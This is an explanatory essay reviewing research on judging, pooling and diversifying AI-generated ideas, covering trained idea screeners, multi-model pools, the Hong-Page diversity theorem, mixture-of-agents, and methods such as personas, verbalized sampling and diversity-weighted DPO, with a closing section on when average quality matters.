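Researchers can train a model to judge ideas using examples of good and bad ones. Xin and colleagues trained small models on 19,670 pairs of research ideas. The better of these models chose the higher-rated idea in 67.8 per cent of the conference pairs and 72.4 per cent of the citation pairs, ahead of all 23 existing judges. It picked the best of four ideas about 41 per cent of the time.

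They then tested the trained judge on picking the best idea from a pool. Models generated seven ideas for each of 60 topics, several judges each chose one idea per topic, and two experts compared the choices. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the trained judge's choice to GPT-5.5's 63.3 per cent of the time, and to that of InternLM2-20B-Reward, a general-purpose reward model, 81.6 per cent of the time. Only the preference over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

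Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the preferences of scientists in their study. In biology, the model agreed with the scientists about which of two hypotheses was more novel 69 per cent of the time. For comparison, two independent reviewers of conference papers preferred the same paper 61 per cent of the time. But the model learns scientists' current taste, which may include a preference for familiar ideas.

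Judging ideas by their actual outcomes avoids that problem. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two research ideas would work better in practice. These models did better than much larger models without this training.

Xu and colleagues, whose experiment showed that withholding part of a task description makes proposals more varied, also built a screener to discard weak proposals. They trained it on 40,733 earlier proposals for the same twelve tasks, along with how well each had worked when its code was run. The screener learned to score the best 5 per cent of proposals above the rest. It did not have to rank the rest correctly, because its only purpose was to avoid discarding good proposals.

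On 5,783 new proposals, the screener could discard half and still keep 82 per cent of the top 5 per cent by utility, whereas random discarding would keep 50 per cent of that top group. The screener beat four ways of prompting a model to judge: scoring proposals one at a time, picking out weak ones from groups, ranking them in lists, and running a tournament of pairs. Showing the model four similar proposals with their results was no better than prompting it without examples. A model trained to predict each proposal's exact score did better than many of the prompts but worse than the screener.

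Suppose quality and scores followed bell curves, with a correlation of only about 0.4 between a judge's scores and quality. The judge would keep 82 per cent of the top proposals after discarding half the pool, but it would pick the better of two random ideas just 63 per cent of the time. An unreliable judge can therefore be good at discarding poor ideas even though it is bad at picking the best one. Such a judge is best used to shorten the list before a more accurate and expensive test, such as running the code or asking a customer panel.

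In a comparison on gene data, the screener mainly helped the system reach good results with fewer tests, while the more varied proposals mainly improved the final result. Using both worked best. The screener needs thousands of tested proposals for the same task, which a company choosing a product name doesn't have. Xu and colleagues did not test it on new tasks.

### When no idea in the pool is good enough

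If every idea in the pool is poor, even a perfect judge can't pick a good one, so the user has to improve the ideas or change their source. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) compared selecting ideas with improving them. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote 16 research ideas on each of ten topics, and each method produced a final list of 50 ideas across the topics. The same model scored the ideas, and Zhang counted those that scored at least 6 and did not duplicate another.

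| Method | Strong, non-duplicate ideas out of 50 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first ideas written | 0 | 3.9 |
| Rerank the ideas and take the top ones | 0 | 2.7 |
| Have the model rewrite every idea on the list | 21.8 | 6.4 |
| Rewrite four random ideas per topic | 22.2 | 6.0 |
| Rewrite four varied, promising ideas per topic | 23.7 | 6.2 |

Reranking produced no strong ideas, and the ideas it chose had a lower average score than the ones the model wrote first. Rewriting raised more than a third of the list above the bar. Choosing which ideas to rewrite mattered much less, since rewriting four random ideas per topic worked nearly as well as rewriting four that Zhang's method picked for promise and variety.

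The scoring favours rewriting, though, because it rewards ideas that name a method, a dataset, a comparison and a way to measure success. A rewrite adds these details whether or not the underlying idea is good. Four judges from other model families also scored the rewritten ideas higher, at 6.9 versus 5.3 on a nine-point scale, but they saw only 72 ideas and used a similar list of criteria. No expert rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

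The failure of reranking also says little about stronger models, because Qwen2.5-3B is a very small judge of its own work.

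## Does a pool from several models beat the single highest-scoring model?

When one model's pool has no good idea in it, the user can add ideas from other models. Companies do the same with people in innovation tournaments, where many people think up ideas separately and the organisers combine them before choosing. Terwiesch and colleagues cite research by Kornish and Ulrich, who found that people working separately repeat few of one another's ideas, even on narrow subjects. Pooling models works as well only if the models differ as much as people do.

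### A pool from four companies

Terwiesch and colleagues took 2,000 ideas for student products from each of four models made by different companies: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They then randomly sampled 25 ideas from each model to make a pool of 100. The table gives one minus the mean pairwise similarity, so higher scores mean more variety.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
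|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of four models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4, prompt with examples | 0.572 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |

The pool scored higher than any single model, but it led GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.007, and their confidence intervals overlap. It scored lower than the students, though that difference could be due to chance. The pool is most useful to someone who doesn't know which model is the most varied. It did well even though a quarter of its ideas came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored only 0.682 alone.

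The scores also imply that ideas from different models were only about 5 per cent further apart than ideas from the same model. A sample of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs, and in this pool 1,200 of them are between ideas from the same model. The four models' own scores average 0.736, so pairs from different models must average about 0.772 for the pool to score 0.763.

This test measured diversity, not the quality of the best idea. Terwiesch and colleagues did not ask shoppers to rate the pooled ideas, and they left the question of how well AI can select among ideas to future research. GPT-4's ideas had already beaten the students' despite being much less varied, so the pool's high diversity score does not show that its best idea was better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

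### What pooling has to gain

Pooling can improve the best idea by making the draws less correlated, but it usually means taking some draws from weaker models. Suppose a user with N draws can spend them all on the best model or take one from each of N other models. The other models are all equally good, and every model has the same quality spread σ. If the selector is perfect, the pool has the better expected best when

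gap in means < σ × m(N) × (√(1 − ρ between models) − √(1 − ρ within the best model))

where m(N) is the expected largest of N standard normal draws and ρ is the correlation in quality between two outputs.

Whether a pool beats the best model depends on how much the models resemble one another. Suppose ten outputs from the best model correlate at 0.5. If outputs from different models correlate at 0.1, the pool does better as long as the other models' mean is less than 0.37 standard deviations lower. If they correlate at 0.4, that gap must be less than 0.10 standard deviations.

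### How much models resemble one another

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 114 people recruited online. They removed 12 people as possible bots, leaving 102. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models would not exaggerate the similarity among models.

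Alternative uses is the unusual-uses task again. In divergent association, participants list ten unrelated words. In forward flow, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind. Wenger and Kenett used embeddings to score each participant's originality. To measure variability, they converted each participant's whole answer into one embedding and averaged the distances between participants' embeddings.

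| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Variability, people | Variability, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Forward flow | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Divergent association | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, but their answers were much more alike than people's. On the alternative uses task, part of this gap in variability seems to come from the length and phrasing of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the gap halved, with variability of 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people.

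The average distance between five Llama models, all made by Meta, was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between the models from seven companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this test, switching from one company's models to several companies' models would have added almost no diversity. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Parikh's census of one-word answers covers newer models and avoids the problems of embeddings by counting two answers as a match only if they are the same word. Most models answered each question eight times, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. The exceptions were also alike. Among models that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of the answers were mustard.

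For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates surveyed about two decades ago. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' trees but only 31 per cent of the students'. If three models each name a tree, all three will name oak about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for three students. Some common human answers almost disappear among the models. For example, 14 per cent of the students named orange as a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

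The comparison is inexact because the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only their first. Naming a tree is also not a creative task, and there is no need for a rare answer. Still, Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is taking three samples from nearly the same distribution.

Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers. The models that differed most were those with little post-training and those that hobbyists had tuned to play characters. The character-playing models' answers were on average about half as probable as those of the leading American laboratories' models. A pool therefore gains more from an unusual model than from another mainstream assistant, but unusual answers can be wrong. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was the most distinctive of all, and in a sample of 22 answers that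 only it gave, 7 were invalid, including "barometer" as a kind of weather.

Wenger told Duke University that she had expected models to resemble one another because companies train them on the same data, "the entirety of the internet", with the same goal. Prompts may not overcome this similarity. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

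Studies disagree about whether models are converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released since 2023 and reports that their answers to open-ended prompts have become more similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25 measures of content and form, and reports that between 2024 and 2026 each model's outputs became more alike, but different models did not become more similar to one another. Parikh found that the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while some recent Claude models became less so. If models are repeating themselves more without becoming more similar to one another, pooling several models is becoming more useful relative to sampling one model repeatedly.

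### Hong and Page's theorem

A well-known result in social science seems to favour the varied pool even when its members are weaker. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compare simulated teams that search for the best solution among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a rule made of three step lengths. The rule (1, 4, 11) checks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. The next member of the team starts from that point, and the team stops when nobody can improve on it.

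With step lengths of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible rules. Hong and Page ranked them by how well each did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the random teams averaged 94.53 and the teams of the best rules averaged 92.56. The best rules tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap was smaller with teams of 20 (94.72 to 93.78) and larger with a maximum step of 20 (96.08 to 93.52).

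Their theorem generalises this under four main assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- No solver can always find the best solution alone.
- For every other solution, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the rest.

Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from this population, allowing repeats. They prove that, at some team size, a random team beats an equally large team of the best solvers from a much bigger draw. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so it can't get stuck before reaching the best solution. If the bigger draw is large enough, the best solvers in it are all copies of the single best one, which sometimes gets stuck.

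The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called the theorem trivial and its use in hiring a mistake. In her example with six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. Fifty copies do no better than one in the model, so the result follows directly from the assumptions. It implies nothing about which of the six an employer should choose. Thompson also found an error. The proof requires every solution to have a different value, but Hong and Page did not assume this.

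Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result, but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. Teams she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Hong and Page's diversity score compares rules position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although both use the same three steps. Members of a team with the maximum score may therefore still search in much the same way, so her test is weak evidence against diversity.

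Other philosophers and social scientists have taken both sides. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical objections "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" but values her discussion of randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports her and proves simple versions of the theorem that don't involve copies or chance. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

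That last view seems right, and the theorem fits language models poorly in any case. Fifty copies of a language model don't give identical answers, because each answer is partly random. Models that share the same favourite answers may also share blind spots, and then none of them can improve on a poor solution. The simulated solvers were also nearly equal, scoring between 84.3 and 87.3 alone in a typical run, while the language models a user chooses among may differ much more in quality.

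### Mixtures against one strong model

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer the same question, then passed all the answers to other models, which used them to write better ones. A system built only from open models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o. On this benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for length.

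In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit of combining answers came from using different models or just from having several answers. They replaced the answers of six models with six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and used the same model to combine the answers in both cases. The combined answers scored 59.1 per cent with the six models and 65.7 per cent with WizardLM only. On its own, WizardLM scored 53.1 per cent, while the six models averaged about 37, so the answers in the mixture were much weaker on average.

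Li and colleagues then chose three models that should suit a mixture, because one was best at general knowledge, one at predicting what short programs do, and one at mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers each, and the general-knowledge model always wrote the final answer.

| Task | One answer from the best model | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
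| General knowledge | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Predicting programs | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Combining six answers from the specialist beat every mixture on every task, although the margin on general knowledge was tiny. On programming and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. In mathematics, combining six of the specialist's answers also lowered the score, apparently because a model weaker at mathematics wrote the final answer. When the specialist combined the answers itself, it scored 69.8 per cent.

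This comparison assumes that the user knows which model is best at each task. Li and colleagues therefore combined the three tasks into one, in which no model was best at every part. On this combined task, two mixtures of models beat repeated answers from one model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

More than 200 further experiments measured answer quality by the models' average score and diversity by the Vendi score. Both helped, but the best results usually came from high-quality answers with relatively little diversity. Mixing models may still work well when the models are about equally good.

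These results also don't show whether a mixed pool is better for someone who keeps only one output. Here a model combined all the answers, so a bad one could mislead it. A good selector can discard bad answers, so weak models should do less harm when someone picks from the pool. They still use up draws that could have gone to the strongest model, and a poor selector may pick their outputs. The tests also had right answers or a single judge, whereas readers of stories often disagree about which is best.

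### When people's tastes differ

Differences in taste are a separate reason to offer a varied pool. In an invented example, one model writes stories that every reader scores 7. Another writes two kinds of story equally often, and each kind scores 9 with half of readers and 3 with the other half. The second model's mean score is 6, so a benchmark would rank it lower.

A reader who takes one story from the second model should expect a 6. A reader who draws several and keeps their favourite gets a 9 unless every story is of the wrong kind, so

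expected score of the best of N = 9 − 6 × (1/2)^N

With two draws this is 7.5, which already beats the first model. With five it is about 8.8.

Applying the break-even rule to average ratings would hide this gain. Every story from the second model averages 6 across the whole public, so the model's quality spread appears to be zero and extra draws appear worthless. A panel that picked stories by average score couldn't help either, because all the stories would tie. Readers gain only when they choose for themselves or someone who knows their taste chooses for them.

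In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern argues that benchmarks ignore differences between people and so favour the "lowest common denominator". In his view, research on "preference learning" mostly predicts what is popular and doesn't model anyone's preferences. He points out that the developers of DPO, a common preference-training method, found that people disagreed up to 35 per cent of the time when comparing summaries. They took this as a reason to let language models do the judging, and did not ask whether different people want different summaries.

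Disagreement alone doesn't prove that tastes differ, because people also make careless choices. To separate the two, a researcher could ask the same people to rate the same outputs twice. If a reader's scores change, a story they picked because they rated it 9 may get a 6 when they reread it. In that case, drawing more stories helps much less than the example suggests.

The example uses one model that writes both kinds of story, but several models could do better. If one model always wrote the first kind and another always wrote the second, a reader could draw one story from each and be sure of getting a 9, while two random draws from the mixed model give only 7.5 on average. This works only if the models differ in ways readers care about, so a pool of assistants that tend to give the same answers may not have this advantage.

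## How can outputs be made more varied, and what does it cost in quality?

Pooling product ideas from four companies' models gave only slightly more variety than the best single model did. Many users have only one model anyway, and they can try to get more variety from it by sampling differently or rewording the prompt. If the model is downloadable, they can also train it further or edit its parameters (weights).

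More varied outputs help someone who keeps only the best one only if their qualities become less correlated and the mean doesn't fall too far. With ten draws, cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 improves the best output as much as raising the mean by 0.2 standard deviations. If a method makes that cut but lowers the mean by more than 0.2 standard deviations, the best output gets worse. Withholding part of the task description made scientific proposals more varied and the best one about 9 per cent better. Most other studies measure variety but not the quality of the best output.

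### Raising the temperature

Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o generate ideas for student products at several temperatures. They measured diversity as one minus the mean pairwise similarity between ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.618 at temperature 0 and 0.679 at temperature 1, compared with 0.773 for the students. Since 1 is the default, most users already get this increase in diversity.

Raising the temperature above 1 adds little variety. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, collected 990 ideas for fitness products from GPT-4o at each of two temperatures, 1 and 1.5, and counted how many combinations of fitness goal, psychological need and product type the ideas covered. The count rose from 89 to 97, while 990 ideas from people covered more than 200. At temperature 2 the text was often too garbled to classify.

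Even at temperature 2, a strongly favoured answer remains much more likely than the alternatives, as in the refund example, but the higher temperature also affects every other word. If it raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an 80-token description has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one, up from less than 1 per cent. The text therefore becomes incoherent before the ideas become more varied.

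### Thirty-five prompts

In a 2024 comparison, Meincke and colleagues measured how 35 prompts affected the variety of ideas for student products, but not their quality. They collected 1,000 ideas for each prompt and averaged the similarity within batches of 100. The table shows a selection of the results, with lower numbers meaning more variety.

| Prompt | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.243 |
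| Chain of thought | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Offer of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| Plain prompt | 0.377 |
| "Most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming | 0.387 |
| Examples of successful ideas | 0.403 |

Most of the prompting techniques made little difference to variety. Telling the model to act as the most boring person alive worked about as well as telling it to act as Elon Musk, which scored 0.385. The one large gain came from chain-of-thought prompting, which splits the work into steps. The model lists 100 short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then writes the descriptions.

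However, the researchers ran this prompt on an early version of GPT-4 Turbo and the others on the original GPT-4, because the original model struggled to follow the steps. Later results suggest that most of the improvement came from the newer model. In Terwiesch and colleagues' test, a later GPT-4 Turbo reached a similarity of 0.244 with a plain prompt, and chain of thought raised GPT-4o's diversity only from 0.679 to 0.698.

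Meincke and colleagues also ran both prompts on the same GPT-4 Turbo model, in sessions of about 1,200 ideas. With the chain-of-thought prompt, 11.7 per cent of the ideas were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 13.8 per cent for the plain prompt. The advantage disappeared by about the 750th idea.

### Different starting points

Terwiesch and colleagues tested more elaborate methods on GPT-4o. For most methods, they generated a large pool of ideas and measured the diversity of 100 of them.

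| How GPT-4o produced the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.773 |
| A random student persona in each session | 0.757 |
| A new solution to a problem that a student had found | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| Chain of thought | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before the prompt | 0.686 |
| Plain prompt | 0.679 |
| Instruction to make each idea bolder, given twice | 0.575 |
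| A fresh session for every idea | 0.452 |

Personas made GPT-4o's product ideas nearly as varied as the students'. Each session began with an instruction to be a specific person, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Constraints, such as a rule that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, worked nearly as well. The sonnets, which added randomness unrelated to the products, made almost no difference.

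The second-best method started with 100 student ideas. For each one, GPT-4o proposed ten other products that met the same need, and the researchers kept one at random. Part of the variety therefore came from the students, who had found 100 different needs.

Asking GPT-4o to make 100 ideas bolder made them more alike. It rewrote each idea twice, and many ended up with similar features, particularly scents. The instruction pushed ideas toward the few features that the model treats as bold.

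Varied personas made the ideas more diverse, but outlandish ones helped less. When the personas were near-identical first-year business students, the ideas' mean similarity was 0.088 higher than that of real students' ideas. The gap was 0.029 with varied student personas and 0.055 with outlandish ones, such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud. The most effective constraints were extreme but possible, such as requiring the product to work at the summit of Mount Everest. Impossible ones, such as requiring it to run on happiness, worked less well.

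Terwiesch and colleagues didn't ask shoppers to rate any of these ideas. Personas of varied students could plausibly improve quality by pointing the model toward real customers' needs. The Everest rule could easily lower it, since few students would pay for that feature.

### Why fresh sessions repeat one another

Asking for each idea in a fresh session gave less variety (0.452) than asking for a list at temperature 0 (0.618). When a model writes a list, its earlier ideas are part of the text it is continuing, so it can avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across fresh sessions. If one idea comes first in 60 per cent of sessions, ten fresh sessions will produce it about six times, while a list of ten need include it only once. Meincke and colleagues also found that GPT-4's most common ideas tended to come early in a response, so taking only the first idea from each session collects the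 most repetitive part of the model's output.

Deng and colleagues compared 99 people recruited online with 99 GPT-4o sessions, each giving ten ideas for fitness products one at a time. A language model then assigned each idea three of 28 categories, one each for fitness goal, psychological need and product type. The first ideas of ten randomly chosen people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. Those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, covered 4.2, where the lowest possible is 3. Ten people who separately ask that model for one idea will therefore get nearly the same kind of product.

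People and GPT-4o both added about 1.02 new categories with each idea after the first, so a single GPT-4o session was about as varied as a single person. The comparison with fifty students could not test this. The gap came from differences between people.

Deng and colleagues tried to recreate those differences with personas. They drew 99 ordinary personas at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, and compared them with 99 personas of well-known fitness innovators. They also tested chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the number of different combinations of goal, need and product type among roughly 990 ideas. People's ideas covered 208 combinations.

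| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Chain of thought | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Famous innovators | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas and chain of thought | 264 | 263 | 274 |

Ordinary personas made sessions start in different places but narrowed each one, because the model kept returning to its character's interests. GPT-4o's rate of new categories fell from 1.02 to 0.88 per idea. Adding chain of thought raised it to 1.07, and personas with chain of thought covered about a quarter more combinations than people did. When people followed the same steps of listing and revising, their ideas became no more varied, so the method seems to help models in particular.

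With chain of thought, the model wrote all ten ideas at once. When Deng and colleagues asked for one idea at a time instead, adding chain of thought to personas helped less. They did not measure quality. Some combinations may be rare because nobody wants them, and the study's count gives these the same credit as good ideas that others missed.

### Generating more ideas

A user can also keep the same prompt and ask for more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how well pools of 100 to 1,000 GPT-4o ideas covered the 200 student ideas. The average distance from a student idea to the nearest one in the pool fell from 0.546 with 100 ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

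Terwiesch and colleagues' claim that this approaches human-level coverage seems too strong. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of 0.522. On the same scale, Meincke and colleagues report a similarity of 0.55 between a wristband that charges a phone and a belt that stores keys and pens, and 0.82 between two travel sewing kits. Even with 1,000 ideas, the nearest match to a typical student idea is probably a different product. The test also doesn't include a second group of students, so it can't show how closely people would match one another.

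Drawing more ideas should not lower their average quality, since they all come from the same source. If the draws are independent and the selector is perfect, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the selected idea by about 0.7 standard deviations. With a selector accuracy of 0.3, the gain is only about 0.2 standard deviations, and someone has to judge 900 more ideas.

### Verbalized sampling

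Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around mode collapse. The model is prompted to give five answers and a probability for each. The prompt can also limit it to unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Lower limits gave more variety.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for a set of responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. The proposed explanation is that a collapsed model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but answers a request for a set of jokes with a typical set, which contains several kinds. In one test, a model answered California 95 per cent of the time when asked directly to name a US state. With verbalized sampling, it gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a public collection of training text.

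The main tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The researchers measured diversity with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100. In a smaller study, 30 people per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
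| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The reported gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares the last column with the first. Just asking for a list accounts for 59 to 89 per cent of the improvement on the embedding measure. Verbalized sampling was 6 to 20 per cent more varied than a plain list. It also received higher human ratings, by a clear margin for poems and stories and a small one for jokes.

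Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, scored the outputs for quality. Verbalized sampling lowered the average score by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 points for two larger ones, on a scale where poems typically scored in the low sixties. Versions that added step-by-step thinking or spread the requests over several turns avoided most of the loss, and they raised the average for the larger models. The human raters judged variety but not quality.

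If the quality of a model's poems has a standard deviation of 10 points, a 2.7-point drop in average quality is 0.27 standard deviations. Someone who draws thirty poems and keeps the best will, on average, get one as good as before if the correlation in quality between the poems falls from 0.5 to about 0.3. You can't tell from average scores whether the correlation falls that far.

*Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Luo, King and colleagues, tested verbalized sampling alongside a rival method of their own. The team ran each of the 100 hand-written NoveltyBench prompts five times and checked whether all five answers were different. They were for 85 per cent of the prompts with verbalized sampling and 15 per cent with ordinary sampling from GPT-5.1, compared with 82 per cent for answers from people. The team had no reason to favour verbalized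 sampling, so its gain in variety appears to carry over to newer models.

### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during post-training. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed one factor in DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, let

x = β × [ln(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))]

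where p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the pull toward the earlier model. The ordinary loss, which training tries to make small, is

DPO loss = −average of ln(1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)))

Training lowers it by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The new version multiplies each pair by δ, the average distance between the preferred answer and all the other answers to the same prompt:

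diversified loss = −average of δ × ln(1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)))

In an invented example, four people write good stories about a dog on the moon. Three are adventures, each 0.15 from the other two, and the fourth, about loneliness, is 0.6 from each adventure. Each story's δ is its average distance from the other three, which is 0.3 for the adventures and 0.6 for the lonely story. If each story is the preferred answer in one pair, the lonely one carries 40 per cent of the total weight instead of 25 per cent. A strange but bad story gets no extra weight, because only preferred answers do.

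Chung and colleagues trained models on stories that Reddit users wrote for shared prompts, using upvotes to judge which were better. Stories from their best model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were about as varied as a set of human-written stories and similar in quality to those from GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. People who compared the model's stories with those from GPT-4o and an ordinary DPO model confirmed that the method added variety while maintaining quality. Quality dropped when there were too few stories per prompt, but a small change to the loss or better training examples fixed this.

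Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) keeps the loss the same but changes the training pairs, so that the preferred answer is unlike the others and the rejected answer is typical. Chung and colleagues note that DivPO still lost some quality in exchange for variety, though in their own experiments its quality matched that of their method. DARLING has the same aim but uses reward training, combining the reward for each answer with a score for how different it is from the model's other answers to the same prompt.

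### Changing the decoding or the weights

Luo and colleagues add randomness at the points where a model settles on a topic. Their method, recoding-decoding, puts a random common noun before the prompt, in a phrase such as "Related to FOOD", and starts each sentence with three random letters that begin a common English word. A model asked for a world history topic might write about pasta and the Silk Road if given FOOD and "Pas", or about Tibetan sky burials if given SKY and "Tib". The model completes each sentence with its normal settings, so the text stays more coherent than at a high temperature, and a second pass corrects the spelling.

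The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to name five interesting battlefields and repeated the request 1,000 times. Ordinary sampling produced 19 different battlefields in 5,000 answers, all in Europe and America, while recoding-decoding produced 1,307 from around the world. Almost all of recoding-decoding's answers were on topic, with a relevance score of 0.98 compared with 1.00 for ordinary sampling.

Relevance is only a minimum standard, though, since a dull battlefield is as relevant as a fascinating one. Luo and colleagues did not measure quality because they think each user has to judge it. They also left out a fact-checking step because it could easily turn unusual answers back into conventional ones, so users who need accurate answers have to check them separately.

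Weight steering changes the model without new training data. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) feed a model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They score each weight by its size times the strength of the signal passing through it. They then find the weights that rank highly for the creative prompts but not for the others, and multiply them by a fixed factor.

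The tests covered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the models listed unrelated words, the share of each model's output made up of its ten most common words fell from about 25 per cent to about 15 per cent. The gain in variety was much smaller on longer answers. The mean similarity among a model's answers fell by 2.4 per cent for unusual uses of objects and 5.5 per cent for invented game-show challenges.

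In the human evaluation, 720 raters judged answers without knowing which came from a modified model. On average, they rated the modified models' unusual uses 0.36 standard deviations higher on originality and 0.43 higher on surprise, but lower on usefulness. They rated the modified models' game-show challenges 0.40 higher on originality and 0.24 higher on creativity. These ratings show that individual answers became more novel, but they are weaker evidence of how much the answers differ from one another.

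The modified models also lost about 3 percentage points on a broad test of factual knowledge. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out the weights that mattered most for the test's questions, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that the weights behind varied answers overlap too much with those behind factual answers to be separated in this way.

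## When is the average the right target, and how should models be compared?

Schapiro and colleagues' modified models wrote more original answers but scored about 3 percentage points lower on a test of factual knowledge. That is a poor trade for someone who looks things up and relies on each answer, but perhaps a good one for someone who wants fifty names for a café and can discard the bad ones.

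### Four situations that favour the average

A service that captions live television sends each line to viewers as soon as the model writes it. It has no chance to compare alternatives, so it should use the model whose captions are best on average. At the same average, more variation in quality hurts, because a garbled line probably annoys viewers more than an elegant one pleases them.

Best-of-N also assumes that bad outputs can be discarded without harm. If a software agent runs its commands on a company's live database, a bad command does its damage before anyone can reject it. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of deleting important records. Ten independent attempts then carry an 18 per cent risk of losing some, so extra attempts make things worse. If the company runs the attempts on a copy of the database, failures are harmless and variety can help.

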